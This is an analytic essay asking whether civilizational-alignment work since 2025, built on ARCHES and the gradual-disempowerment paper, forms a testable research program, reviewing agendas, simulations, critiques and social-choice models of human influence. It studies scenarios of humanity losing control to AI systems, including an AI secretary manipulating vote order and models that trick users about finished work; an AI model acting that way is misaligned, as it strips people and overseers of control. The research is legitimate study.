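# Has Civilizational-Alignment Work Since 2025 Produced Technical Research or a Conceptual Framing?

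## ARCHES, gradual disempowerment and the tests for a research program

Civilizational alignment is the problem of keeping societal systems, made up of humans, institutions and AI systems, responsive to human interests. It differs in scale from AI alignment, which usually concerns whether a single AI system does what its operator or developer wants. Even if every AI system in a society did what its owner wanted, the society could still drift into a state that almost nobody in it would have chosen.

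Most of the vocabulary comes from two texts, both co-written by David Krueger. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) sets out twenty-nine directions for technical research, four of them for settings in which many people rely on many AI systems at once. In *Position*, released in January 2025 and later published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and states in small steps, without an AI revolt. They call this gradual disempowerment.

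The work inspired by the 2025 paper might be a research program or a framing. A research program has defined quantities and shared methods, and its results can contradict its hypotheses and serve as the basis for later work. A framing is a way of describing a problem. It directs attention, which can be valuable, but it does not itself produce results that could prove wrong.

### Delegation and its four categories

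Critch and Krueger use "delegation" to mean that some humans want something done and hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. They chose the term so that none of their arguments would depend on an AI system having a point of view. They then sort cases by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, always giving the number of humans first.

In single/single delegation, one person relies on one system, as when a traveller asks an assistant program to book a flight. In single/multi delegation, one person relies on several systems. A shopkeeper who runs separate programs for prices, stock and advertising has to worry that a discount will empty the shelves before the stock program reorders. In multi/single delegation, several people rely on one system, as when a family shares one heating controller but disagrees about how warm the house should be. In multi/multi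 delegation, many people and many systems interact. For example, if all the tenants and landlords in a city leave the searching, screening and haggling to software agents, each agent may serve its own client well, but nobody decides the resulting rents.

An institution can count as one stakeholder if it is coherent enough for an AI system to model it as one person, but Critch and Krueger leave open when that holds. A hospital might count as one stakeholder or several, depending on how far its doctors, managers and trustees agree. The categories therefore describe how an analyst models a situation at least as much as the situation itself.

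Most technical safety work up to 2020 concerned single/single delegation. Critch and Krueger thought this focus could mislead because, according to their multiplicity thesis, single/single cases tend not to stay that way. Once a powerful system works for one user, outsiders want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about what to do with it. The creators also have reason to sell copies, and rival groups have reason to reproduce its capabilities.

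ARCHES leaves open whether society can handle multi/multi delegation, in which many people delegate to many AI systems, by ordinary, non-technical means. As grounds for hope, it cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which came only fourteen years after scientists found that CFCs damage the ozone layer. As grounds for concern, it cites the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a consequence of competing firms' use of trading algorithms. It makes no forecast, but offers what it labels a value judgement, that it is wise to think through multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. This advice is sensible, but no result could count against it, so the testable content has to come from the research directions.

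Four directions fall under multi/multi delegation:

- Direction 26, capacity oversight criteria: find out what resources a group would need to build a dangerously powerful system, so that outsiders know whom to audit.
- Direction 27, social contract learning: enable AI systems to respect the unwritten terms on which people, businesses and states deal with one another.
- Direction 28, reimplementation security: stop individual stakeholders from altering their own AI systems in ways that endanger everyone else in the interaction.
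- Direction 29, human-compatible equilibria: find economic and social roles in which nobody gains by replacing the human with a machine.

The worry behind the 2025 paper also appears in ARCHES, outside these four directions, in a discussion of hazardous social conditions. Critch and Krueger describe an economy in which autonomous corporations have outcompeted every human institution, perhaps beginning in finance or supply chains and moving on to mining and forestry. If these corporations could sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity would lose its trade leverage over them. Nobody in particular would have made that economy safe, because nobody in particular would have deployed it. Critch and Krueger also discuss human enfeeblement, in which people grow physically or mentally weaker by relying on AI. They recommend tracking agreed measures of attention span, literacy, numeracy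 and similar abilities so that a general decline would be noticed.

The two texts differ over which harm counts. Critch and Krueger wrote about extinction and deliberately left out futures in which people survive but do badly. By their standard, an economy in which machines do most of the trading is bleak, but it threatens survival only because its waste and resource use would probably make the Earth unlivable for humans. Kulveit and colleagues don't need that step because they count the permanent loss of human influence as a catastrophe in itself. This shortens the argument but makes the outcome harder to observe. Observers would mostly agree on whether humanity had died out, but they would need a definition of influence before they could agree on whether humanity had lost it.

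### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues start by claiming that economies, cultures and states have stayed roughly in line with human interests largely because none of them could function without human participation. A firm needs workers and customers, and a song or a creed needs people to pass it on. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a government that mistreats all of them at once is in trouble. In the January version, they make the stronger claim that the alignment has been stable *only* because people were necessary.

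On this account, people steer these systems explicitly, through means such as voting and consumer choice, and implicitly, because the systems depend on them. An employer who cannot easily replace skilled staff has a reason to keep them healthy even if no law requires it, and a ruler whose soldiers might refuse an order has a reason not to give it.

AI then removes the dependence. This only requires AI to be the more competitive choice in one function after another, from labor and decision-making to art and companionship. It can happen without hostile machines or coordination among their developers, and each replacement can look reasonable to the person who makes it.

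When institutions no longer depend on people, people lose the implicit control that dependence gave them. Their explicit control weakens too, because consumer choice counts for less when people do less of the earning and spending, and votes count for less when the state no longer relies on voters for anything else. AI systems also pursue institutions' existing aims more effectively, including aims that already conflicted with what people want, such as a media company's pursuit of attention.

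Economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, and cultural shifts change how people vote and buy. People who lose ground in one domain might therefore win it back through another, for example by voting to tax the machine economy or by joining boycotts after a cultural backlash. But if human influence is falling in all three domains together, people are less able to use any one of them to repair the others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become effectively irreversible, which makes their argument an existential claim rather than a list of social problems.

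The argument depends heavily on its premise about the past, which historians and economists could check. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, who contribute little to an army or a factory, though a defender can answer that pensioners vote and live among people whom the state does need. Oil states offer a cleaner comparison, because their governments can live on a resource instead of on their citizens' work. Many of them are unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway is not. Raymond D (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a follow-up post by one of the paper's authors, lists Norway among the historical cases that somebody ought to study. If institutions built while states depended on their citizens usually outlast that dependence, the argument would be much weaker.

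The same post collects objections from readers of the paper. People could keep pace with the machine economy by owning shares in it. Total wealth might grow faster than the human portion of it shrinks. People could use aligned AI to solve the problem, or new technology might favor coordination among citizens over oppression by governments. The first two objections depend on property rights lasting when owners do little of the work and perhaps none of the enforcing. Raymond D expects that by default these rights would not last, and complains that many existing models more or less assume them. The question is still open, and a model in which property rights can fail is worth building because its results could support either side.

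*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, examines the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a separate one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It identifies an assumption common to scenarios of this kind, that technical progress in AI continues without interruption while people lose influence. The assumption matters because people would remain necessary if progress stalled early, while a single leap in progress might cause a sudden loss of control before the gradual one had got far.

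Raymond D thinks some readers miss part of the argument when they reduce it to the claim that competition will become more dangerous to humans as AI improves. Raymond D argues that influence-seeking patterns already exist in society and can spread without any competitor to beat. Some drugs, for instance, strengthen one drive within a person at the expense of the rest, and give the user no competitive benefit. On this view, a world government strong enough to regulate competition would solve at most part of the problem. This broader reading may be closer to the intended argument, but it is harder to test because it gives fewer conditions under which the process should stop.

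ICML published the paper as a position paper, its category for papers that argue for a view. In eleven pages, Kulveit and colleagues call for both technical research and governance work on the slow erosion of human influence. Since a position paper doesn't need experiments, it is fairer to judge this one by what they and others have since done with it.

### "Ecosystem alignment" and "civilizational alignment"

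Kulveit and colleagues cite ARCHES, but for a narrower point than the resemblance suggests. They quote a statement from its overview that research on the global impact of AI should account for the side effects of many AI systems interacting. In ARCHES, that statement refers to the section on single/multi delegation, where one stakeholder oversees many systems, rather than to the later section on multi/multi delegation.

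In its proposed remedies, however, "Gradual Disempowerment" reaches the multi/multi problem by its own route. It calls for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep human values and agency intact within large systems that include both people and AI. Much of this is the question that Critch and Krueger had asked: how can many people with different interests keep many interacting AI systems working for them?

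The restatement does change which cases are covered. Delegation requires a person who delegates, but a translator whose clients have all switched to software has delegated nothing, and she loses influence without any system failing to follow an instruction. Ecosystem alignment covers her case directly, whereas in ARCHES only Direction 29 and the passages on economic displacement come near it. Ecosystem alignment also treats a market or a bureaucracy as something that can itself be aligned or misaligned. But it gives researchers less working detail. Critch and Krueger supplied a motivating scenario, existing work to start from and a warning about side effects for each direction, while "ecosystem alignment" was introduced as a name for a field that somebody should found.

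The term "civilizational alignment" seems to have come out of online discussion, and no single paper clearly introduced it. On the forum LessWrong, someone asked who was working on it, under the heading *is civilizational alignment on the table*. They said that existing social systems are already unaligned in practice and that market and organizational dynamics make AI more dangerous, and they expected progress on these problems to help with AI alignment too. Someone replied with the names of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, the AI Objectives Institute and PIBBSS, and said LessWrong was an unfavorable place for this line of thinking.

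In May 2025 Raymond D used the phrase as a heading, "Civilisational Alignment / Hierarchical Agency", and summarized the concern about gradual disempowerment as the need to "align civilization before it becomes much more powerful and ceases to need us". He added that civilization partly shapes what people want, so influence runs both ways, and that a healthy society also has to shape citizens who want it to stay healthy. This makes civilizational alignment hard to measure, because if a system can change what people want, their getting what they want is weak evidence that they are in charge.

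### Six tests

In 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge a body of work as it develops. He argued that a research programme has a hard core of claims that its members do not give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when results disappoint them. Lakatos did not object to these adjustments, but he called a programme progressive when they yield new predictions, some of which turn out to be right, as when Newtonian astronomers predicted the return of Halley's comet. He called it degenerating when the adjustments only explain away what has already happened.

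A natural candidate for the hard core of gradual disempowerment is the claim that institutions serve people because institutions depend on people. The program risks degenerating because "gradual" sets no timetable, so supporters can take falling wages as evidence that the process is under way and rising wages as evidence that it is at an early stage. They can do this for decades unless somebody says in advance what should change, in which direction and roughly when.

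The tests below apply that standard to particular pieces of work. The first four concern whether a piece is the kind of research a program needs, and the last two concern whether it belongs to this program.

1. It has a defined quantity or formal object. "Human influence" could mean labor's share of income, or the chance that a vote changes a policy, or a person's ability to act on considered values. People who argue about it without choosing can all be right. The definition need not be numerical: a game with stated players, moves and payoffs will do.

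2. Its result could have come out otherwise. This is Lakatos's demand for risky predictions in its plainest form. For an experiment, some possible outcome must count against the hypothesis. Mathematics needs more care. A theorem that follows at once from assumptions chosen to produce disempowerment risks nothing, whereas a search for the conditions under which people keep their influence might find those conditions easy to meet.

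3. Another team can repeat the method. A prediction that only one group is able to check has not passed much of a check. This test is hard on studies of company records, where outsiders may be able to read the procedure without being able to run it, and hard on simulations with unpublished settings.

4. Later work builds on it. Lakatos judged series of theories, never a theory on its own. To build on a result is to use its definition, data or theorem in such a way that an error in the earlier work would damage the later. Young work is at a disadvantage here, since a paper from the summer of 2026 has had little time to find successors. Lakatos himself advised leniency towards programmes in their infancy.

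5. Its subject includes many humans and many AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, illustrates the need for this. It concerns situational disempowerment, in which one person's beliefs, value judgments or actions go astray in a given situation, and it distinguishes this from the more permanent and structural kind in the 2025 paper. The two might connect. Teams of humans and AI assistants could outcompete people working alone, and if the humans in those teams are themselves disempowered, important work could drift away from human values. But that is a hypothesis about how individual effects add up, and evidence about individual users does not establish it.

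6. It descends from this literature. Critch and Krueger expected that people would pursue many of their directions for reasons unrelated to existential safety, and plainly people do: research on auctions, voting rules and multi-agent learning would continue if nobody had written either text. Economics has its own neighboring distinction. Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?*, separate direct alignment, whether a system accomplishes the goals of its operator, from social alignment, which takes in its effects on larger groups or on society. If all such work counted, a framing could look productive merely by renaming what already existed. Signs of descent include a problem statement taken from ARCHES or the 2025 paper, or a design choice that makes little sense without them. Failing this test is no mark against the quality of the work.

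The tests exclude citation counts and attendance figures, which are easier to collect but measure attention. A successful framing attracts attention too, so high counts would be expected whether the work had produced technical research or a conceptual framing. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites Kulveit and colleagues while criticizing them, so a citation does not imply agreement. Attendance depends on travel money and fashion as well as on findings. *Aligning what?*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, covers efforts to align things above or below the level of the individual AI system. It names Jan Kulveit and the AI Objectives Institute among those involved and estimates the equivalent of five to ten full-time staff. With so few people, one well-funded workshop could multiply the number of participants in a weekend without producing any results.

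## Agendas and conceptual papers since January 2025

In late May 2025, four months after the paper on gradual disempowerment, Raymond D published a list of follow-up projects, with twelve entries under four headings. He aimed for breadth over depth and thought that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in ten to twenty hours. He also promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received.

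### Twelve projects

Four entries are conceptual. One is to forecast how gradual disempowerment would unfold alongside other dangers, such as coups, misaligned AI and AI systems that build better AI systems. The 2025 paper is easiest to explain with those dangers held fixed, but they won't stay fixed in any real future, and remedies for one may worsen another. Raymond D's example is a single nationalized AI laboratory, which would probably ease the race between developers and make misuse less likely, but might also make a coup easier and leave citizens weaker against the state.

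Another conceptual entry is to write the best version of each objection to the paper and state the assumptions it needs. One such objection is that humanity will have every incentive to solve the problem anyway, so extra effort belongs elsewhere. There is also an entry on what would remain of the problem if competition were under control. Raymond D thinks frictionless bargaining between aligned AI delegates would weaken many of the dangers but not all, and he points out that people within governments also compete, through flattery, coalition-building and vote-buying. The fourth conceptual entry, roughly his main focus at the time, is about what a good and feasible future would look like and how people would exert influence in it. He wants researchers to consider the answer that nobody should ever build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual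 work.

Two entries call for social science. In one, researchers would study when something that economic models treat as fixed, such as property rights, currency or the norm against aggression, has given way in the past and why it holds now. The other calls for case studies, including the Meiji Restoration, Company rule in India, the printing press and the mostly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy. These projects could easily produce unwelcome results. For example, a historian could trace how much land, income and office British aristocrats kept, and for how long, as the state gradually stopped needing them. If they kept a good deal for generations, the claim that influence follows necessity would need revising.

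The single entry on indicators covers which features of the world would show human influence falling, how to measure and forecast them, and how to use the measurements to address the underlying problem rather than just improve the numbers. Governments are a difficult audience for this work because they may have their own reasons to reduce human influence. Raymond D called work on indicators the project he most wished he could do himself but was making no effort to do. He also thinks red tape against disempowerment is crucial in the short term but basically doomed in the long term.

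Five entries appear under a technical heading. Researchers would simulate societies of hundreds of AI agents to see how ideas spread and whether groups can escape bad but stable arrangements. They would study how language models move from imitating agency to having their own goals. They would also build tools to improve government, such as provably neutral AI mediators and ways to disclose information while preserving privacy.

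They would also build AI that complements people, and benchmarks that score a person and a system working together. Raymond D says developers neglect this because training a model to ask questions at the right moment is harder than training it to trick users into thinking it did what they wanted, and because tests with human users are expensive. A more pessimistic commenter on his post argued that automating 90 percent of the tasks captures almost none of the value, because of the long tail of remaining cases, so removing people is worth more than keeping them. If that empirical claim is right, complementary AI will lose in the market unless somebody subsidizes or requires it.

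The last technical entry is hierarchical agency, which Raymond D himself warned was "pretty conceptual".

### Wholes and parts

Raymond D thinks that anyone who considers only a civilization or only its members will misjudge the problem, because each shapes the other. Someone who considers only the civilization may see nothing to worry about, reasoning that we are the civilization and so whatever comes next must be its proper successor. Someone who considers only the members will want to give individuals more power, for instance through stronger democracy, and will overlook that people sometimes vote against their long-term interests and take many of their preferences from the institutions their votes should correct.

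Fitting citizens to the civilization instead sounds like totalitarian brainwashing. Raymond D therefore wants a "friendly Leviathan", neither too strong nor absent, and a fairly formal description of how one could stay that way. He suggests extending game theory, which normally starts from a fixed list of players. The extension would let an analyst treat a parliament as one player, a few parties or several hundred members, and would relate the goals at one level to those at the next. It should explain, for example, why the US Constitution does not lead to centralization of power.

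Kulveit makes the same request in *Hierarchical Agency*, a forum post written as a conversation with the AI model Claude. He calls the larger agent a superagent and its members subagents, and is interested in systems where it is useful to think of both layers as agents. This sense of "useful" comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may treat a thing as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict it. A superagent doesn't have to be powerful, so even a university's tea society, which has very little agency, can qualify.

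Researchers could apply this criterion without waiting for a theory. They could forecast a ministry's decisions from its officials' goals, forecast them again with the ministry's own supposed goals included, and compare the results. According to *A Phylogeny of Agents*, whether a fully automated firm is aligned can also depend on whether an analyst describes it as a market, a predictive system or a single maximizer. Two researchers might therefore agree on every fact about the firm and still disagree about whether it is aligned.

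Raymond D expects the full version of the theory to be "super hard and super important". His best guess is that people will have to wait for aligned proto-AGIs to solve it for them, though he thinks it can't hurt to try in advance. He adds that a solution might set off a scramble for power, and that it would be better for this to happen while people still have a decent amount of influence. He also would not be surprised if most of the pieces already existed and the answer looked obvious in retrospect, as game theory and information theory do.

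The agenda's remedy needs capable AI, so it may come too late if people lose influence while AI is becoming capable. It would also require people to trust AI systems to design the arrangement that keeps people in charge. Economists and political scientists use different models for different parts of a society, and nobody has shown that keeping a government responsive takes more than that.

### What the conceptual papers claim and what could refute them

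In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that the main route to disempowerment after AGI would be policy myopia, the familiar tendency of governments to deal with visible crises and neglect slow structural risks. AI systems that rank information by the attention it attracts would push emergencies to the top. Experts in prevention would then leave, human deliberation would begin to look slow and costly, and institutions would delegate more. Eventually their staff would lack the skill to challenge the AI's recommendations, and the values built into the system would stay in force after people's values had changed.

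In the paper's statement of contributions, Sahoo mentions having "implemented experiments". These had no human subjects and tested no AI system. They consist of a numerical simulation, with a comparison of US budget figures in an appendix. The main equation of the simulation is

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[C_t \text{ unused}])$$

Here $C$ is the human capacity to contest and change AI recommendations, $D$ is the share of decisions that people delegate, $\delta$ is the erosion that delegation causes, and $\alpha$ is the further loss when capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets $\delta$ at 0.08 and $\alpha$ at 0.09, so an institution that delegates everything and leaves its capacity unused loses 17 percent of its remaining capacity each year, and half of its original capacity in under four years. A second equation makes delegation rise as capacity falls. In the baseline run,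 capacity crosses a point of no return after fifteen to twenty years. Standard safeguards, such as registers where people can challenge decisions, delay this but do not prevent it.

Nothing in the main equation can make $C$ rise, so the model assumes the decline it is meant to demonstrate. Sahoo varied the two loss rates from 0.02 or 0.03 up to 0.15, which moved the date between eight and fifty years but left the endpoint the same. He took the unchanged endpoint as a sign of robustness, but positive loss rates could never have produced a recovery. He also reports that a full redesign of institutions puts capacity on a path to recovery, which the equation as written does not allow.

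With a recovery term, the endpoint would depend on how quickly institutions rebuild. If full capacity is 1 and institutions rebuild a share $r$ of the missing capacity each year, then under the worst baseline losses capacity settles at $r/(r+0.17)$ instead of falling to zero. That is about 23 percent if $r$ is 0.05 and half if $r$ is 0.17. Whether people lose control permanently would depend on $r$ and on where the point of no return lies. Researchers could try to estimate $r$ from agencies that lost a function and later rebuilt it.

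The budget comparison uses real data. By Sahoo's classification, federal prevention spending fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and did not recover when the economy did. He says these sums were about 86 and 52 percent of total federal spending, which would make the total roughly $175 billion. Actual federal spending is in the trillions, so the percentages make sense only as shares of a much smaller total, perhaps prevention and emergency spending combined.

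The comparison tested the idea to some extent, because spending could have recovered. But AGI had no part in those budgets, and other causes could produce the same pattern, such as the caps on discretionary spending that Congress passed in 2011. Sahoo acknowledges that one country is not enough, and that his model treats outrage as coming from outside the system, a fault he finds in the standard safeguards. One of his proposed measures, the rate at which officials challenge AI recommendations, would provide a better test. If delegation grew for years and officials still challenged recommendations as often and as successfully, that would count against his idea.

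In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) start from constitutional law. They argue that lawmakers are wrong to treat every AI system as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure, because some systems now work as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They propose checks and balances among the four. They count a system as an actor if others must arrange their behavior around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. For example, when a bank freezes an account because a fraud-detection program flagged it, the bank is responding to another actor. They can call the program an actor without taking a view on whether it is conscious.

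Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe their arguments as largely conceptual and limit their proposals to liberal democracies with market economies. They describe the idea of AI as an actor as a diagnostic frame. No observation would refute such a frame, although it could prove unhelpful. But a particular system can fail to meet the criterion for an actor. The bank's program is not an actor if staff easily overturn its flags every day. The criterion may also be too broad, since drivers arrange their behavior around traffic lights, respond to them and cannot override them. Excluding traffic lights requires some of the further qualities that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list, such as opacity even to a system's designers.

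They also hold that a market is a coordination mechanism, not an actor, because it makes no decisions. This limits what their proposal can do about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a whole economy could drift away from human interests. That could happen even if every AI system in it were easy to override, so checks on individual AI actors might not prevent it.

Other papers try to define what humanity would lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Including "reset" is useful because a population might get everything it once asked for and be unable to ask for anything else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the influence people have at a given time, scored from 0 to 1, from the probability that they lose it permanently. It counts disempowerment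 as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain influence, so a low score alone would not establish a catastrophe. But the score is only conceptual shorthand, and it doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people, so a dictatorship and a democracy might receive the same number.

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) addresses a narrower question. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence even if they were able to shut AI systems down. This is a more definite claim than a new definition, because an off switch is the safeguard many people would think of first. Four of the 2025 paper's six authors mentored the project.

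### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes the most thorough objection to gradual scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He credits Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh, with bringing economics, politics and culture into the discussion of AI risk. But he thinks they draw on the social sciences only superficially and treat technology as the driver of events. In his reading, every feedback loop in both scenarios makes matters worse, and people passively watch their society decline.

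Jedlička describes five groups of mechanisms that could send events in other directions:

- Interpretation: people act on what they believe about a technology, and their beliefs can change the outcome, as when depositors who fear a bank's failure withdraw their money and cause it.
- Mobilization: beliefs can organize people for and against a technology. The Luddites attacked textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have fought for rules on AI. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, opposing "anti-AI radicals" whom it has displaced.
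- Lock-in: early decisions can bind later generations, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did for its railways. Choices about training data, or about open and closed models, might do the same.
- Divergence between countries: the European Union's labor protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could lead to futures unlike the American one.
- Psychology: people may grow attached to AI systems or rebel against them. He cites a study in which children formed strong bonds with wordless robots within days. Against this he sets reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that seems to be under threat.

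The mechanisms lead him to the idea of a social singularity, a break in the course of society that people cause because they expect AGI. It could happen before AGI exists. The forecast might even turn out to be false if enough people believed it and acted to stop it from coming true.

Part of this criticism does not apply to Kulveit and colleagues. They allowed for resistance through votes and boycotts, but thought these would lose force. They also expected AI-equipped security forces to prevent a revolution, as Jedlička notes. The Luddites are a poor counterexample because they lived in an economy that needed workers, under a state that needed soldiers, and the state defeated them anyway. Kulveit and colleagues also cannot think that technology determines everything, since they call for research and governance to prevent the outcome. Raymond D says the easiest way to present the argument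 is to hold the other AI problems fixed and project this one forward. That makes the argument a conditional projection, which leaves out a social backlash, among other things.

Jedlička's argument about timing is stronger. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, while studios still needed scripts. If people in many occupations organize while they still have leverage, they might secure lasting protections, and a projection based on one trend cannot show whether they will organize early enough. Researchers could investigate this by checking whether strikes over automation succeed less often in occupations where software already does more of the work.

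His point about countries is also strong. The 2025 paper warns of a "global and permanent" loss, so very different political systems would all have to end up in the same condition. A defender could answer that competition would force them together, because a country that kept people in jobs that machines did better would fall behind. But that answer works only if protecting human roles is expensive enough to make a country fall behind, and nobody knows yet how expensive it would be.

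Jedlička's account is even harder to refute, because attachment would explain acceptance of AI, reactance would explain revolt, and a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He concedes that he has not produced a predictive model and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. His most useful contribution is his call for negative feedback, which a modeler can put into an equation, for example as the recovery rate missing from Sahoo's model.

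### Should conceptual work come first?

A bad early definition of human influence could mislead a whole field. If economists measured influence by labor's share of income, they would miss people's lack of influence in a society that paid them well but never consulted them. Distinctions matter for the same reason. *Who's in Charge?* separates situational disempowerment from deference, because a patient who follows a doctor's advice does not lose control by doing so. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies this reasoning to armed forces. It calls for exploratory research towards a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and expects detection methods to follow as the concept becomes clearer.

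The arms-control paper can also support the opposite view, because in June 2026 it repeated three research priorities from the 2025 paper: distinguishing helpful AI from AI that displaces human influence, finding the tipping points, and measuring whether interventions work. The first of these is a matter of definition, and it was still on the list after almost a year and a half. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the economic part of the scenario into a flowchart that ends with people unable to afford basic necessities. It labels the risk unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear, but these labels add no new predictions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a gradual accumulation of local delegations and credits the idea to Kulveit and colleagues. The literature has added terms faster than testable claims, though some repetition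 is natural in papers that cover many risks and give this one a few paragraphs.

Concepts and measurements can also develop together. People used thermometers for roughly two centuries before William Thomson proposed an absolute temperature scale in 1848, and he could work from their readings. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a similarly rough measure. Its index compares what a person could have achieved alone with what they achieve under an AI adviser's influence, judged by their original goals. With a defined index, critics can identify exactly what it gets wrong.

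The case for waiting is strongest for hierarchical agency, where even the people who want a theory are unsure what it would look like. It is much weaker for most items on Raymond D's list. A historian doesn't need a theory of how small agents make up larger ones to study why Norway's government stayed answerable to its citizens after the oil money arrived.

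## Formal models of human influence

Comparing human influence over Norway's parliament with influence over a bank or an army requires a common measure, and mathematics has at least two. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, describes who can settle an outcome. Information theory can describe how much one person's actions change what happens next. Two papers from 2026 apply these tools to the loss of human influence, and economists have modeled that loss as a decline in wages, ownership or skill.

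### Decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) draws on social choice theory to model how AI could reduce people's collective capacity to shape outcomes. Moon and Boudreaux wrote the report for RAND, an American research institute, and present the model as a way to track gradual disempowerment.

The basic unit is the decisive coalition. A coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members rank one option above another, the collective decision does too, whatever everyone else wants. *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) uses this standard definition. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and the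 mix of humans and AI systems in them.

In a five-member body that decides by three votes, for example, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If three members are human and two are AI systems, seven of the ten have a human majority. If an AI system replaces one of the humans, only three do, and one coalition has no humans. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over the seats one at a time.

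| Members | Coalitions with only humans | Coalitions with a human majority (including all-human ones) | Coalitions with no human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 humans, 1 AI system | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AI systems | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 3 AI systems | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 human, 4 AI systems | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 AI systems | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The body has ten minimal coalitions of three members throughout, so only their composition changes. The result still depends on which summary measure an analyst uses. The average human share of a coalition falls by 20 percentage points with each replacement. The number of coalitions with a human majority does not change at first, then drops to seven, three and zero. Moon and Boudreaux hope to detect nonlinear acceleration in the loss of agency, and in this example only the count of human-majority coalitions would show it.

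They identify three routes by which people lose agency. The first, human disenfranchisement, leaves fewer humans in decision-making roles. If two of five humans leave and are not replaced, decisions take two votes out of three, and the minimal coalitions shrink from three members to two. The second, AI enfranchisement, gives AI systems decision-making power. If two AI systems join the five humans and decisions take four votes out of seven, there are 35 minimal coalitions, of which 25 have a human majority and 10 are half human. The humans can still decide without the AI systems, but the AI systems' two votes are enough when only two humans vote with them.

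The third route is agenda control. The AI systems cast no votes but shape which options reach the people who do. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three, because people would not know about the options that AI had excluded. Even the order of the options can be enough. Suppose the five members are human trustees of a hospital who can fund a clinic, a scanner or a car park:

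- Trustees 1 and 2 prefer the car park, then the clinic, then the scanner.
- Trustee 3 prefers the clinic, then the scanner, then the car park.
- Trustees 4 and 5 prefer the scanner, then the car park, then the clinic.

The clinic beats the scanner by three votes to two, the scanner beats the car park by three to two, and the car park beats the clinic by four to one. An AI secretary that schedules the votes can therefore produce any of the three results, because the option left out of the first vote always wins the second. For example, if the clinic faces the scanner first, the clinic wins and then loses to the car park.

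All ten minimal coalitions in this example are entirely human, so an analyst who counted coalitions only at the vote would miss the secretary's influence. If the secretary could also keep options off the ballot, the analyst might treat it as a member whose consent every option needs, and each minimal coalition would then consist of three trustees and the secretary. Competent analysts could disagree about which description to use, so the metrics may be hard to reproduce even though the arithmetic is simple. Analysts would also have to decide what counts as an AI system's preference, since the definition of decisiveness needs one.

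### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux also derive a formal end state for the loss of agency, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This condition describes how concentrated power is but does not specify who holds it. A jury that must be unanimous satisfies it, because its only decisive coalition is the whole jury. An observer would also need to know who is in the coalition to tell whether people had lost control.

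*Graph Aggregation* (2016) sets out the mathematics behind this kind of structure. The two most important properties are that a decisive coalition stays decisive when other members join it, and that the members shared by any two decisive coalitions are also decisive as a group. In a finite group, these properties mean that every decisive coalition contains the same core decisive coalition. Majority voting among five trustees lacks the second property, because trustees 1, 2 and 3 are decisive and so are trustees 3, 4 and 5, but trustee 3 alone is not.

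Requiring consistency can supply the missing property. Suppose the hospital needs a single ranking of the three projects. Trustees 1, 2 and 3 put the clinic above the scanner, and trustees 3, 4 and 5 put the scanner above the car park. If both groups get their way, a consistent ranking must put the clinic above the car park, which only trustee 3 wants. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem generalizes this. When there are at least three options, any rule that follows unanimous preferences, always produces a consistent ranking and treats each pair of options separately makes one member a dictator.

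According to *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation*, the main purpose of the last condition, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, is to prevent people from manipulating the agenda. A group that insists on this condition along with Arrow's others ends up with a dictator. To prevent agenda manipulation without one, the group may have to accept a rule that occasionally reverses a preference everyone holds.

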